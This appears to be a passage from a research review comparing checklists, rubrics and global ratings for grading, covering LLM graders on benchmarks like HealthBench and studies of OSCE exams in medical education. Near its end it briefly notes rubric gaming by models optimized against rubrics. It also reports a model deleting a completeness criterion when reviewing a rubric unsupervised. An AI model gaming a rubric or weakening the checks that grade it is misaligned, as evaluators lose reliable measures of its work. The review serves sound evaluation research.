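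Dev and colleagues recommend one overall score as the default, with checklists as an option for small models and tasks with many items. But the essay results may favor overall scores because the experts had also graded the essays with a single score. The researchers left out reasoning models, and the five models they tested are now old, so the advice may not apply to current graders.

Other experiments also suggest that splitting up a judgement has no consistent benefit. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall and separate judgements of essays and of how well responses followed instructions. Simpler prompts did not reliably bring model graders closer to people, but adding context and a few representative examples tended to help. Agreement tended to fall under a cautious rule for combining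 criteria, which ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model graders with checklists written by GPT-4o. When graders chose the better of two responses, six of the eight were least accurate without a checklist. Many of these pairs were designed to mislead graders, which may be why a checklist helped. The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a grader's repeated verdicts disagreed. This often improved choices between two responses but did not significantly improve scoring of single responses.

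Which method works better also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which, on tasks that required complete answers, graders that made one overall judgement with a detailed rubric did better than graders that checked each point separately. A grader that checks one point at a time may find it harder to notice that something important is missing.

Fixed criteria can make model graders more consistent with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a model wrote five to eight criteria for each question, and every grader used the same list. The correlation between graders was 0.82, compared with 0.35 when they scored a few abstract qualities. But the benchmark has no comparison with human experts, so the more consistent scores were not necessarily more accurate.

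Separate scores may also be less independent than they appear. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined how models grade second-language learners' writing. A model's overall score sometimes matched human scores for a particular aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. This is partly because good writers tend to be good at several things, and it may also partly reflect a halo effect in the human scores. Either way, a high correlation with human scores on an aspect doesn't show that a grader has judged that aspect on its own.

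### Comparing two responses

Graders can also make an overall judgement by choosing the better of two responses. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, both by choosing between pairs and by scoring with rubrics written by legal experts. The researchers had used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels of quality. Rankings based on the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rankings based on rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubrics.

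The gap was much smaller for single judgements. Pairwise choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time and rubric scores about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With roughly 50 judgements per task, even a modest tendency to choose correctly produces an accurate ranking.

This is a poor result for the rubrics, but the cause may be their criteria more than their format. Rubric scores reflect only the differences that the criteria cover, and the prompts may have changed qualities the criteria left out, such as persuasiveness. The lawyers making pairwise choices could also compare two responses directly, which isn't possible when giving a single response a global rating.

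### Changing the form or changing the expert

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare the effect of the grading form with the effect of the person using it. Six models answered each of the benchmark's 413 business questions for European executives. Two experts independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on five broad aspects, marked it against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements written for that question, and ranked the responses by preference. Arnal and colleagues call the five ratings a rubric, but these are closer to a global rating. The table shows how well the resulting rankings matched.

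| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Same expert: preference and ratings | 0.77 |
| Same expert: preference and checklist | 0.67 |
| Same expert: ratings and checklist | 0.68 |
| Two experts: preference | 0.34 |
| Two experts: ratings | 0.35 |
| Two experts: checklist | 0.43 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.77 means two rankings order about 13 of the 15 pairs of responses the same way, and a tau of 0.34 means about 10. Replacing the expert therefore changed the ranking much more than replacing the form. The figures for a single expert are probably somewhat high, because an expert who already prefers one response may also mark its checklist more generously.

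Experts agreed slightly more when they used checklists than when they gave overall ratings. Agreement between their rankings of the responses was 0.43 with checklists and 0.35 with ratings. Raw scores show a larger gap, with correlations between experts of 0.52 for checklists and 0.29 for ratings, but the rankings are a better guide to how much the checklist helped because they avoid two problems with raw scores. Some checklists were harder than others, which raises the checklist correlation without helping experts agree on which response is better. Differences in how strictly experts grade may also lower the correlation for ratings.

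These disagreements mostly averaged out over 413 questions. The average ratings and the average checklist scores put the six models in the same order.

However, the checklists showed a much larger gap between models and people than the five-point ratings did. Experts wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions, and these met 94.9% of the checklist requirements. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met 61.9% across the full benchmark. On the five-point ratings, the gap was only 4.33 to 4.14. The experts who wrote the reference answers had also written the questions and checklists, and had revised them until an automatically graded model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This would widen the checklist gap regardless of the quality of the answers. The low checklist scores still partly reflect a real difference in quality, since evaluators preferred the human answer to every model's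 answer in 74% of the rankings.

### Separating the format from the criteria

Most of these studies change the format and the criteria together. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, changed them one at a time. They created 12 imaginary cloud computing systems with known security problems and 72 short reports about them, 24 correct and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed or invented problem. A model grader then applied either six criteria that one of the researchers had written for each system or twelve that a model had written.

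The grader received the same criteria in three formats. The first was a checklist. The second was a paragraph, and the grader gave a single overall verdict. In the third, the grader scored each criterion from 1 to 5, and a report needed at least 4 on every criterion to pass. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| Format | Six human-written criteria | Twelve model-written criteria |
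|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each criterion scored 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Every combination caught all the flawed reports. The format made almost no difference, but the choice of criteria determined whether nearly all the correct reports passed or nearly all failed. Changing the grader shifted the checklist results by only a few points, although all three graders were Claude models and might share tendencies.

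The number of criteria does not explain the gap. With only the four most important model-written criteria, 20.8% of correct reports passed, compared with 95.8% for four human-written ones. Correct reports failed the model-written criteria because those criteria required things the task did not include, such as advice on how to fix a problem.

The scoring was conjunctive, so a report had to meet every criterion. Small errors then add up quickly. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, then:

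share of correct reports that pass = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

In a related test with a shorter set of model-written criteria, allowing reports to miss one criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. HealthBench uses compensatory scoring, so missing an unnecessary criterion would lower a response's score but not fail it.

Format did matter on a second dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries that people had checked against their sources. The grader passed 41% of the responses that people considered faithful when it used ten model-written criteria in a checklist, and 75% when the same criteria were in a paragraph. Some criteria prohibited any inference beyond the source, although answering a question from several passages often requires some. One such inference was enough to fail a response on the checklist, but the grader could treat it as minor when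 making an overall judgement. Much of the apparent effect of format therefore came from the rule for combining the verdicts on individual criteria.

Removing the criteria altogether caused the opposite problem. When asked only whether a security report was correct, all three graders passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a problem, because they had no instruction to check for completeness. With a general 1-to-5 scale, the results depended more on how strict each grader was. When a report needed the top score on every aspect to pass, one grader passed 12.5% of correct reports and another passed 79.2%.

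A poor set of criteria can be hard to detect. One model-written set caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.056, or about 89%. On a balanced set, it would be 52%, little better than guessing. Asking a model to review its own criteria did not help, but showing it 36 reports labeled as correct or flawed raised the share of correct reports that passed to more than 80%.

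The sample of correct reports was small, and whoever wrote the six successful criteria knew which flaws the reports would contain. Real experts cannot anticipate every error. Asgari and colleagues tested this by adding 12 reports that left out a security problem the checklist's writer had not anticipated, and the human-written checklist caught none of them.

The family physicians' low scores in Hodges and colleagues' study probably had more to do with which steps earned marks than with the checklist format. A list of only the questions that affect the diagnosis might have suited them better, although this result alone cannot confirm that. Other differences between checklists and global ratings come more from the format. An examiner's stringency can affect a global rating more, while a checklist misses good work and errors that its author did not foresee.

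A rubric can combine the two forms to reduce this last problem. After seeing the labeled reports, the model in Asgari and colleagues' experiment added a criterion asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. This is an overall judgement written as a checklist item, and the main grader caught all 12 unplanned omissions when using it. When the researchers later had the same model review the rubric without labels, it deleted the criterion for nearly every system, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note.

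## Can a language model replace the expert grader?

Agnoli and colleagues scored Google's AI summaries with HealthBench rubrics, which required verdicts on 41,180 criteria. Their coders had no clinical expertise, and physicians could not realistically have graded that many criteria by hand, so they used GPT-4.1. Most large rubric benchmarks use a model grader for the same reason. To check whether a model's verdicts can be trusted, researchers ask experts to grade a sample of the same responses against the same criteria and compare the results.

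### Measuring agreement with experts

Raw agreement is a poor measure when most criteria are met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the HealthBench physicians 77% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report macro F1, which *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines in two steps. Each verdict, "met" and "not met", first gets its own F1:

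F1 = 2 × shared ÷ (2 × shared + extra + missed)

"Shared" is the number of times the grader and the expert both gave that verdict. "Extra" is the number of times only the grader gave it, and "missed" is the number of times only the expert did. Macro F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 values, so both verdicts have equal weight even if one is rare. A macro F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

The table compares two invented graders on 100 verdicts, of which the expert marked 77 as met.

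| | Always answers "met" | Reads the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 77 | 59 |
| Only the grader says "met" | 23 | 6 |
| Both say "not met" | 0 | 17 |
| Only the grader says "not met" | 0 | 18 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 76% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The careless grader has slightly higher raw agreement, even though it would never detect a missing emergency call. Macro F1 reveals this failure, but it does not weight criteria by their points, so an error about plain language counts as much as an error about calling an ambulance.

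### HealthBench's test of GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians who had marked responses against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. The invented grader that reads the responses has almost the same score, and about a quarter of its verdicts differ from the expert's, including half of its "not met" verdicts. This is only a rough guide to what 0.709 means, because other patterns of error could produce the same score.

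Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. These percentages are probably macro F1 values, because physicians' raw agreement in the same data was 77.5% and their macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the HealthBench paper, GPT-4.1 ranked between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians on themes such as emergencies, communication and uncertainty.

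OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 as a grader covered only the 34 consensus criteria. About 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied were each written for a single conversation, and the test did not check how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

### Graders in 2026

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer benchmarks use newer graders. HealthBench Professional, for example, uses GPT-5.4, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). But newer graders do not clearly agree better with the original HealthBench physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical models, tested the open model Gemma-4-31B on the full set of physician verdicts and found a macro F1 of 0.698. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 cases and found 0.707.

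Results were better in a Japanese study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians independently marked a response to each conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared nine grader configurations with the final verdicts on 997 criteria, most of them specific to one case.

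| Test | Grader | Macro F1 of grader | Macro F1 between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Nine configurations | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |

All nine model configurations scored higher than the physicians' 0.756, but the comparison favors the models. The physicians' score measures how well one physician matched another, while the models were compared with settled verdicts, which contain fewer individual mistakes. Against those settled verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any model, though this comparison favors the physicians because the settled verdicts came largely from their own verdicts. A fair test would need another physician who had no part in settling them.

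More capable models were not necessarily better graders. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, did best with its reasoning mode turned off, and GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger commercial model, did worst. GPT-6.1-Sol's scores for whole responses differed from the settled scores by an average of 0.26 on HealthBench's scale, slightly more than the 0.235 difference between the two physicians' scores. Reasoning before the verdict did not improve grading by Qwen or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

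All nine configurations were also stricter on average than the settled verdicts. Combining several would therefore not remove the bias, and their scores would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard.

Rankings are less sensitive than scores to the choice of grader. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, used three graders on HealthBench. One consistently gave the highest scores and another the lowest, but all three ranked the finished models in the same order. *MeditronFO* found that the gap between its grader's scores and GPT-4.1's depended on the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable.

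### What "as good as another physician" means

Matching physicians' verdicts is different from being correct. Suppose that every criterion has a correct verdict and that physicians make mistakes independently. For two of them to agree 77.5% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time:

0.871² + 0.129² = 0.775

Even a perfect grader would then agree with any one physician only 87% of the time, so Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement limits a grader's macro F1. GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 therefore does not mean that it is wrong whenever it differs from a physician.

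The opposite problem arises when physicians share a mistake. Suppose nearly all of them would accept the same outdated advice in 10 out of 100 cases. A model that applied that advice would match them on those cases, and one that applied the current guidance would not. The second model would be 10 percentage points more accurate but agree with physicians about 10 points less. Comparing graders with physicians cannot reveal the shared mistake, however many physicians take part.

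Some tests are also easy to pass. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* had three senior physicians mark responses to 159 items and used their majority vote as the standard. The model grader would pass if its macro F1 was at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so a weak grader could pass more easily. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above a minimum.

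Even if a single model grader makes only as many errors as a physician, it repeats the same errors across the whole benchmark. If it accepts "seek help if the pain gets worse" as telling someone to call an ambulance now, every model that writes this way gains undeserved points.

### Agreement among models

Because expert verdicts are expensive, developers often use several model graders and treat their agreement as a sign that the rubric is clear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether improving that agreement also makes the graders agree more with people.

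Han and Kim's method uses no human verdicts. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded a set of examples, and the researchers identified the parts of each rubric that the models disagreed on most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those parts using the disputed examples and the graders' explanations. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the results.

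Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the graders, corrects for chance, and works with more than two graders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The table shows how rewriting the disputed parts changed agreement on three datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among models | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
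| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversations (USR) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric made the models agree more with each other but no more with the human experts. The interval makes a gain in agreement with the experts of more than about 0.02 unlikely. The choice of parts clearly mattered for agreement among the models, because rewriting other parts barely changed it. Those other edits led to slightly higher agreement with people on both summaries and conversations, but these differences could be due to chance.

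This is probably because a disputed instruction has several reasonable readings. Rewriting the instruction leads the graders to follow the same reading, but the procedure doesn't show which one the human experts intended. For example, a rewrite of the chest-pain rubric could specify whether "plain language" allows the word "angina" without matching what the physician meant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear instructions and a small number of human verdicts to decide how to fix them.

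HealthBench was a weaker test because the rewrite changed only 5 of its 34 consensus criteria, and these applied to 15% of the cases. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Before any rewriting, the majority verdict of the five models had a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority. This is not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709, but it gives no sign that a panel of newer models does better.

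The three Claude models also agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. The two groups differed in model size as well as in whether the models shared a maker, so the cause is uncertain. Still, agreement within one family of models is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

### How wording and prompts change verdicts

The instructions that accompany a rubric can matter as much as the choice of grader. When Han and Kim gave the same five models HealthBench's official grading prompt instead of simpler instructions, macro F1 fell from 0.681 to 0.619.

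Huynh and colleagues tested several rubric changes on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both now old. Only the models received the new versions. The human graders whose scores served as the standard had used the original rubrics. The table shows Kendall's tau between model and human scores for word choice in one set of school essays, and for whether responses followed instructions.

| What the model received | GPT-4o, essays | Llama, essays | GPT-4o, instructions | Llama, instructions |
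|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 0.439 | 0.527 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One request per criterion | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One request per criterion, plus examples and context | 0.554 | 0.507 | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate request helped most with instructions, where a model that answered all the questions at once tended to say "yes" to nearly everything. Examples and context helped GPT-4o grade essays but made Llama slightly worse on this criterion. They did little for instructions, perhaps because each response had its own questions and the examples used different questions. A change that improves one grader therefore needs to be tested again on another.

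Graders can also misjudge negatively worded criteria. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it with a made-up response consisting entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. HealthBench's grading prompt includes a warning about a similar mistake with criteria that carry negative points.

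Sometimes the grader applies a rubric's wording correctly, but the wording is wrong. Hisada and colleagues graded answers to a chest-pain question translated from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese. The machine-translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses met that criterion, although 48 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. After physicians corrected the rubric, those 48 met the criterion. One response from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the machine-translated rubric and 0.84 under the corrected one.

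The other six responses still failed because they recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. A physician might well have accepted some of them. In conversations that were identical in both versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed when the wording of the criterion changed. Some of these changes came from inconsistency in the grader, since 7.3% of verdicts changed even when the wording stayed the same.

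### Fixed checklists with cited evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to make grading more consistent by settling the interpretation of a rubric in advance. Their method, RULERS, has three steps:

1. A model turns the experts' rubric into a detailed checklist once, and software locks it so that every text is graded with the same version.
2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. Software checks the citations against the text.
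3. A statistical model converts the results into a final score, using 200 texts that people have already scored. This step, called calibration, corrects for a grader that is too strict or lenient or that uses the scale differently from people.

The researchers measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each error in proportion to its square. Giving a 1 instead of a 5 is therefore penalized 16 times as heavily as giving a 4. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, including a test in which the researchers calibrated its ordinary scores in the same way.

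| Task | One overall score | Overall score with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Text written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone produced about a third of the improvement on essays and just over half on the other two tasks. The rest may not all come from better grading, because RULERS gives the statistical model several scores to combine, while the ordinary method gives it only one. The additional scores give the model more room to fit how people weigh different qualities.

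Citing evidence made a smaller difference. Removing that step lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, which is close to the margin of error. The main benefit of citing evidence may be that a person can check a verdict more quickly. But software can confirm only that a quoted sentence appears in the text, not that it justifies the verdict. Omissions are even harder to verify, because a response that never mentions an ambulance, for example, contains no sentence to quote.

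On summaries, a simpler checklist method agreed with people better than RULERS did when either of two Llama models was the grader. The tests also included no medical tasks, and each new task needs its own set of human scores. RULERS therefore reduces expert grading but does not remove the need for it.

### Models grading medical students

Researchers have also used model graders in the OSCE itself. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 score ten recorded interviews between students and simulated patients, mostly from transcripts. Experts had already scored the interviews on a 28-item communication scale, with each item rated from 1 to 5, and had agreed on 174 scores in total.

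| Measure | Range across models and prompts |
|---|---|
| Same score as the experts | 27–44% |
| Within one point | 67–87% |
| Same side of the line between 2 and 3 | 75–88% |

The two higher rows are less impressive than they look. A grader that gave every student a 3 would be within one point of the experts whenever they gave a 2, 3 or 4. If most students scored 3 or more, a grader could also do well on the last measure by passing everyone. Raw agreement is misleading in HealthBench for the same reason, and macro F1 would have helped to reveal the problem here.

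GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores when it graded the interviews five times (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98), but those scores often differed from the experts'. Asking the models to list relevant statements first, or showing them examples, did not improve accuracy overall.

The models were good at grading whether the student clarified and verified information, assessed the patient's motivation and offered encouragement. They were bad at grading whether the student acknowledged the effect of the illness on the patient's life, avoided jargon and reached a shared plan. Geathers and colleagues suggest that models handle concrete behaviors better than items that need subtle judgement. But avoiding jargon seems like a concrete behavior too, so this explanation seems incomplete. Each item was graded on at most ten interviews, so the ranking of items is only approximate.

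However, a much larger study they cite supports the idea. GPT-4 judged from 2,027 recorded OSCEs whether the student had summarized the patient's medical history, and its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.88. This was a single yes-or-no question about whether the student had said something specific.

The pacing of the interview and non-verbal skills could not be scored from a transcript, so Gemini 1.5 Pro scored these two items from the videos. Its alpha with the experts was −0.47, meaning they disagreed more than chance would predict. The videos often showed only one speaker at a time, which hid how the student and the patient reacted to each other. Newer models may interpret video better, but they would need recordings that show both people.

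## Do people change their behavior when they know the checklist?

A family physician who skips routine questions loses marks on many checklists, but a student who knows that those questions earn marks can ask more of them. In 2002, McIlroy and colleagues tested whether students adapt this way. They randomly assigned 57 medical students to two groups before a ten-station OSCE, telling one group that examiners would score them with checklists and the other that examiners would use global ratings. The examiners did not know what each student had been told, and they filled in both forms for everyone.

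The students who expected checklists scored higher than the other group on the checklists but lower on the global ratings. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain this, because a stronger group should have scored higher on both.

The test compared the groups on the gap between each student's two scores (F(1,55) = 5.5, p < 0.05). If the groups were about equal in size, the gap differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expectations matter, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

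McIlroy and colleagues attributed the result to students changing their behavior to suit the form they expect. What the students did differently cannot be seen from the scores alone. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, which discusses the experiment, suggests that a checklist encourages students to be thorough, while ratings of broad aspects encourage them to be more focused and pay more attention to the patient. Students also have only a few minutes per station, and checklists that just count questions give no credit for summaries, empathy or explanations. In interviews recorded by Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, a third of all remarks were not questions or other common types, and summaries, empathy and explanations made up much of that third.

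### Why the scores became more consistent

The experiment had a second result. Scores were more reliable across stations in the group that expected checklists, whichever form the examiners used.

| Reliability across ten stations | Students expecting checklists | Students expecting global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist scores | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Global ratings | 0.74 | 0.63 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, the students expecting global ratings would have needed about 26 stations instead of ten for their checklist scores to reach a reliability of 0.63. Chance may explain some of the difference between 0.40 and 0.63. With about 28 students in a group, the true reliability estimated at 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.7.

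Even if the difference is real, the checklist group's scores were not necessarily better measures of clinical ability. If students learn a fixed routine and use it at every station, those who have learned it well will score higher throughout the exam than those who have not. Scores then become more consistent, but partly because the exam now measures how well students know the routine. Knowing what to expect could also improve the measurement, since students might stop guessing what the examiner wants, which would remove some of the random variation from their scores.

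An invented example compares the two effects. Assume that clinical ability and command of the routine are unrelated, and that "error" is what remains after averaging over ten stations. Then:

reliability = (ability + routine) ÷ (ability + routine + error)

correlation with ability = √(ability ÷ (ability + routine + error))

| | Ability variance | Routine variance | Error variance | Reliability | Correlation with ability |
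|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Students learn a routine, some better than others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Students stop guessing what earns marks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Reliability rises by the same amount in both cases, but the scores measure ability less well in one and better in the other. The learned routine has the same effect as the length bias in Kishore's simulation. McIlroy's checklist group received lower global ratings, which suggests that less guessing was not the whole explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a measure from outside the exam, such as how the students later treated patients.

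The experiment took place at one school and used an instruction in place of real preparation. Being told about a checklist might lead a student to ask more questions, but weeks of practice on particular items could have a larger effect. However, knowing the content in advance does not always help. *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* describes earlier findings on leaked OSCE material as mixed.

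### How students prepare

Rudland, Wilkinson and colleagues used a questionnaire and focus groups to study how fifth-year medical students in New Zealand prepared for an OSCE that counted toward their results. The questionnaire had an 84% response rate. Students usually decided what to study from a list of examinable problems, past papers and a booklet of OSCE checklists that a former student had compiled. They mostly practiced on each other and rehearsed routines.

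Rudland and colleagues found no evidence that a practical exam led medical students to go onto the wards and learn from patients, as medical schools often hope it will. They suggest, however, that students may have drawn on their clinical experience without realizing it. The exam did seem to encourage students to study together.

Newble found the opposite in the early 1980s, after a school introduced a new clinical exam. Surveys of recent graduates, covering the year before the change and the three years after it, indicated that students needed to spend more time learning on the wards to pass. One possible reason for the difference is that a new exam has few past papers, and no former student has had time to compile a booklet of checklists. If so, the benefit might fade as the exam becomes more predictable.

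Trainees in Uganda also had mixed experiences. Opoka, Kiguli and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of postgraduate trainees on the impact of objective structured clinical examinations*, held focus groups with 27 doctors specializing in pediatrics. Most said the OSCE had led them to study widely and improve their practical and communication skills. One had learned from a communication station to find out what a child's mother already knew before explaining anything, and now did this with real families. But another found the exam so routine that it was hard to fail, and a third said trainees behaved like different people on the ward and in the exam.

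Shahabuddin, Zainuddin and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Medical Students Learn from an OSCE?*, heard similar accounts from 35 students in Indonesia. Most described learning about diseases in more depth and practicing how to connect symptoms with a diagnosis. But some prioritized memorizing the checklist, and one said that certain examiners rewarded students who could go through it fluently. Others guessed the diagnosis from the simulated patients' predictable behavior. A lecturer from the school led the discussions, so students may have been reluctant to admit to shortcuts.

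All four studies rely on what students and graduates reported. They are useful for learning how people prepare, but they cannot establish whether the preparation made anyone a better doctor.

### What examiners and simulated patients notice

Examiners tend to be more critical of the exam's effects. In *OSCE rater cognition*, Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022) interviewed 31 senior doctors in England, Scotland and Ireland who had recently examined final-year students. The doctors described their thoughts aloud as they watched videos of students at OSCE stations. Many believed that the exam distorted students' behavior. One complained that first-year students wanted to know only how they would get marks, when the aim was to train "doctors, not OSCE-passers". Another remembered a student who clearly understood a task that the others had merely rehearsed, but who earned no extra credit because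 the form had no box for that understanding.

Simulated patients have noticed some of the same behavior. For *'Why didn't they see my scars?'*, Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021) interviewed seven who worked at a medical school in Belfast. One had two large surgical scars on her abdomen, but student after student examined her and announced that there were no scars or signs of liver disease. Another told a student that the character's mother had died a few days earlier, and the student replied, "fantastic!" That student would still get a mark on a checklist that records only whether they asked about the family.

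Patients also described a student who spent so long comforting someone with a probably fatal diagnosis that he was missing items on the examiner's form. They still saw value in a core list of clinical skills, and one compared the exam to a driving test, in which learners hold the wheel in a way that few experienced drivers do. They also thought students could exploit things other than the form. One would advise students to sound confident even when they didn't know what they were talking about, which is more likely to improve a global rating than a checklist score.

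Some examiners in Hyde and colleagues' study departed from their instructions in response to rehearsed performances. They looked for signs of real experience, such as an easy manner with the patient or a confident technique. One rewarded a good question even if it was not on the form, and another was willing to move a student along to bring out their best work. Experienced examiners seemed more comfortable doing this than newer ones, one of whom would tick only what a student had done.

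Departures like these can protect a capable student from a poor checklist, but they also make the result depend more on the examiner and can remove useful safeguards. One experienced examiner thought it would be harsh to fail an otherwise good student for not asking a depressed patient about suicidal thoughts. An examiner who follows that view is using compensatory scoring, even if the form was meant to make the question essential.

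The interviews cannot show how common such departures are. Hyde and colleagues gave the examiners no checklist to complete, so the evidence is mainly what the examiners said they would do. The videos showed only competent students, and 22 of the 31 examiners had more than six years' experience.

### When practicing the checklist teaches the skill

Rubric gaming means raising a score without improving the quality the rubric is meant to measure. It is a concern for models optimized against rubrics as well as for students. Practicing the items on a rubric is not gaming if the practice also improves that quality. Both gaming and useful practice can raise the score, so researchers need to look at something the rubric does not score to tell them apart.

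The best evidence that people can learn from a checklist comes from training in medical procedures. In simulation-based mastery learning, trainees take an initial test, practice on a simulator with feedback, and must reach a minimum checklist score before moving on. *Simulation-based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents’ Ability* describes a course on using a wire in a vein to control the heart's rhythm. Trainees had to complete at least 28 of the 30 checklist items to pass, and the 21 who fell short on the first test after training had to retake it.

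Doctors can miss steps even in procedures they have done before. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* cites a study in which only 17% of traditionally trained graduates passed a checklist for inserting a dialysis catheter. In another study, none of 17 trainees passed, although most had inserted catheters before.

Barsuk, Cohen and Feinglass (2009), in *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, checked whether this kind of training helped patients. They trained 92 residents to insert catheters into large veins and tracked bloodstream infections in an intensive care unit. Infections fell, even though the hospital was already using other proven precautions. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated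 bloodstream infections*, found that infections also fell at a community hospital.

These results are hard to explain as gaming, because an infection rate is not an item on the checklist. But neither study assigned residents to training at random, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care*, a review of 38 papers, lists several catheter studies that compared trained doctors with earlier groups. It also includes a randomized trial in which the 90 trained doctors succeeded on their first attempt significantly more often than the 95 doctors in the control group.

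A checklist works well for inserting a catheter because many of the steps are part of doing it safely. Cleaning the skin protects the patient even if the doctor does it only to pass a test. The steps are also much the same for each patient, and an examiner can see whether the trainee has done them. By contrast, a student can say "no scars" without having looked. A memorized list is also a poorer guide for an interview, because the choice and order of questions depend on the patient's answers.

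The Ugandan trainee's experience suggests that a checklist can still help teach communication. Asking what a parent already knows is useful in many conversations, if the doctor listens to the answer and adjusts the explanation.

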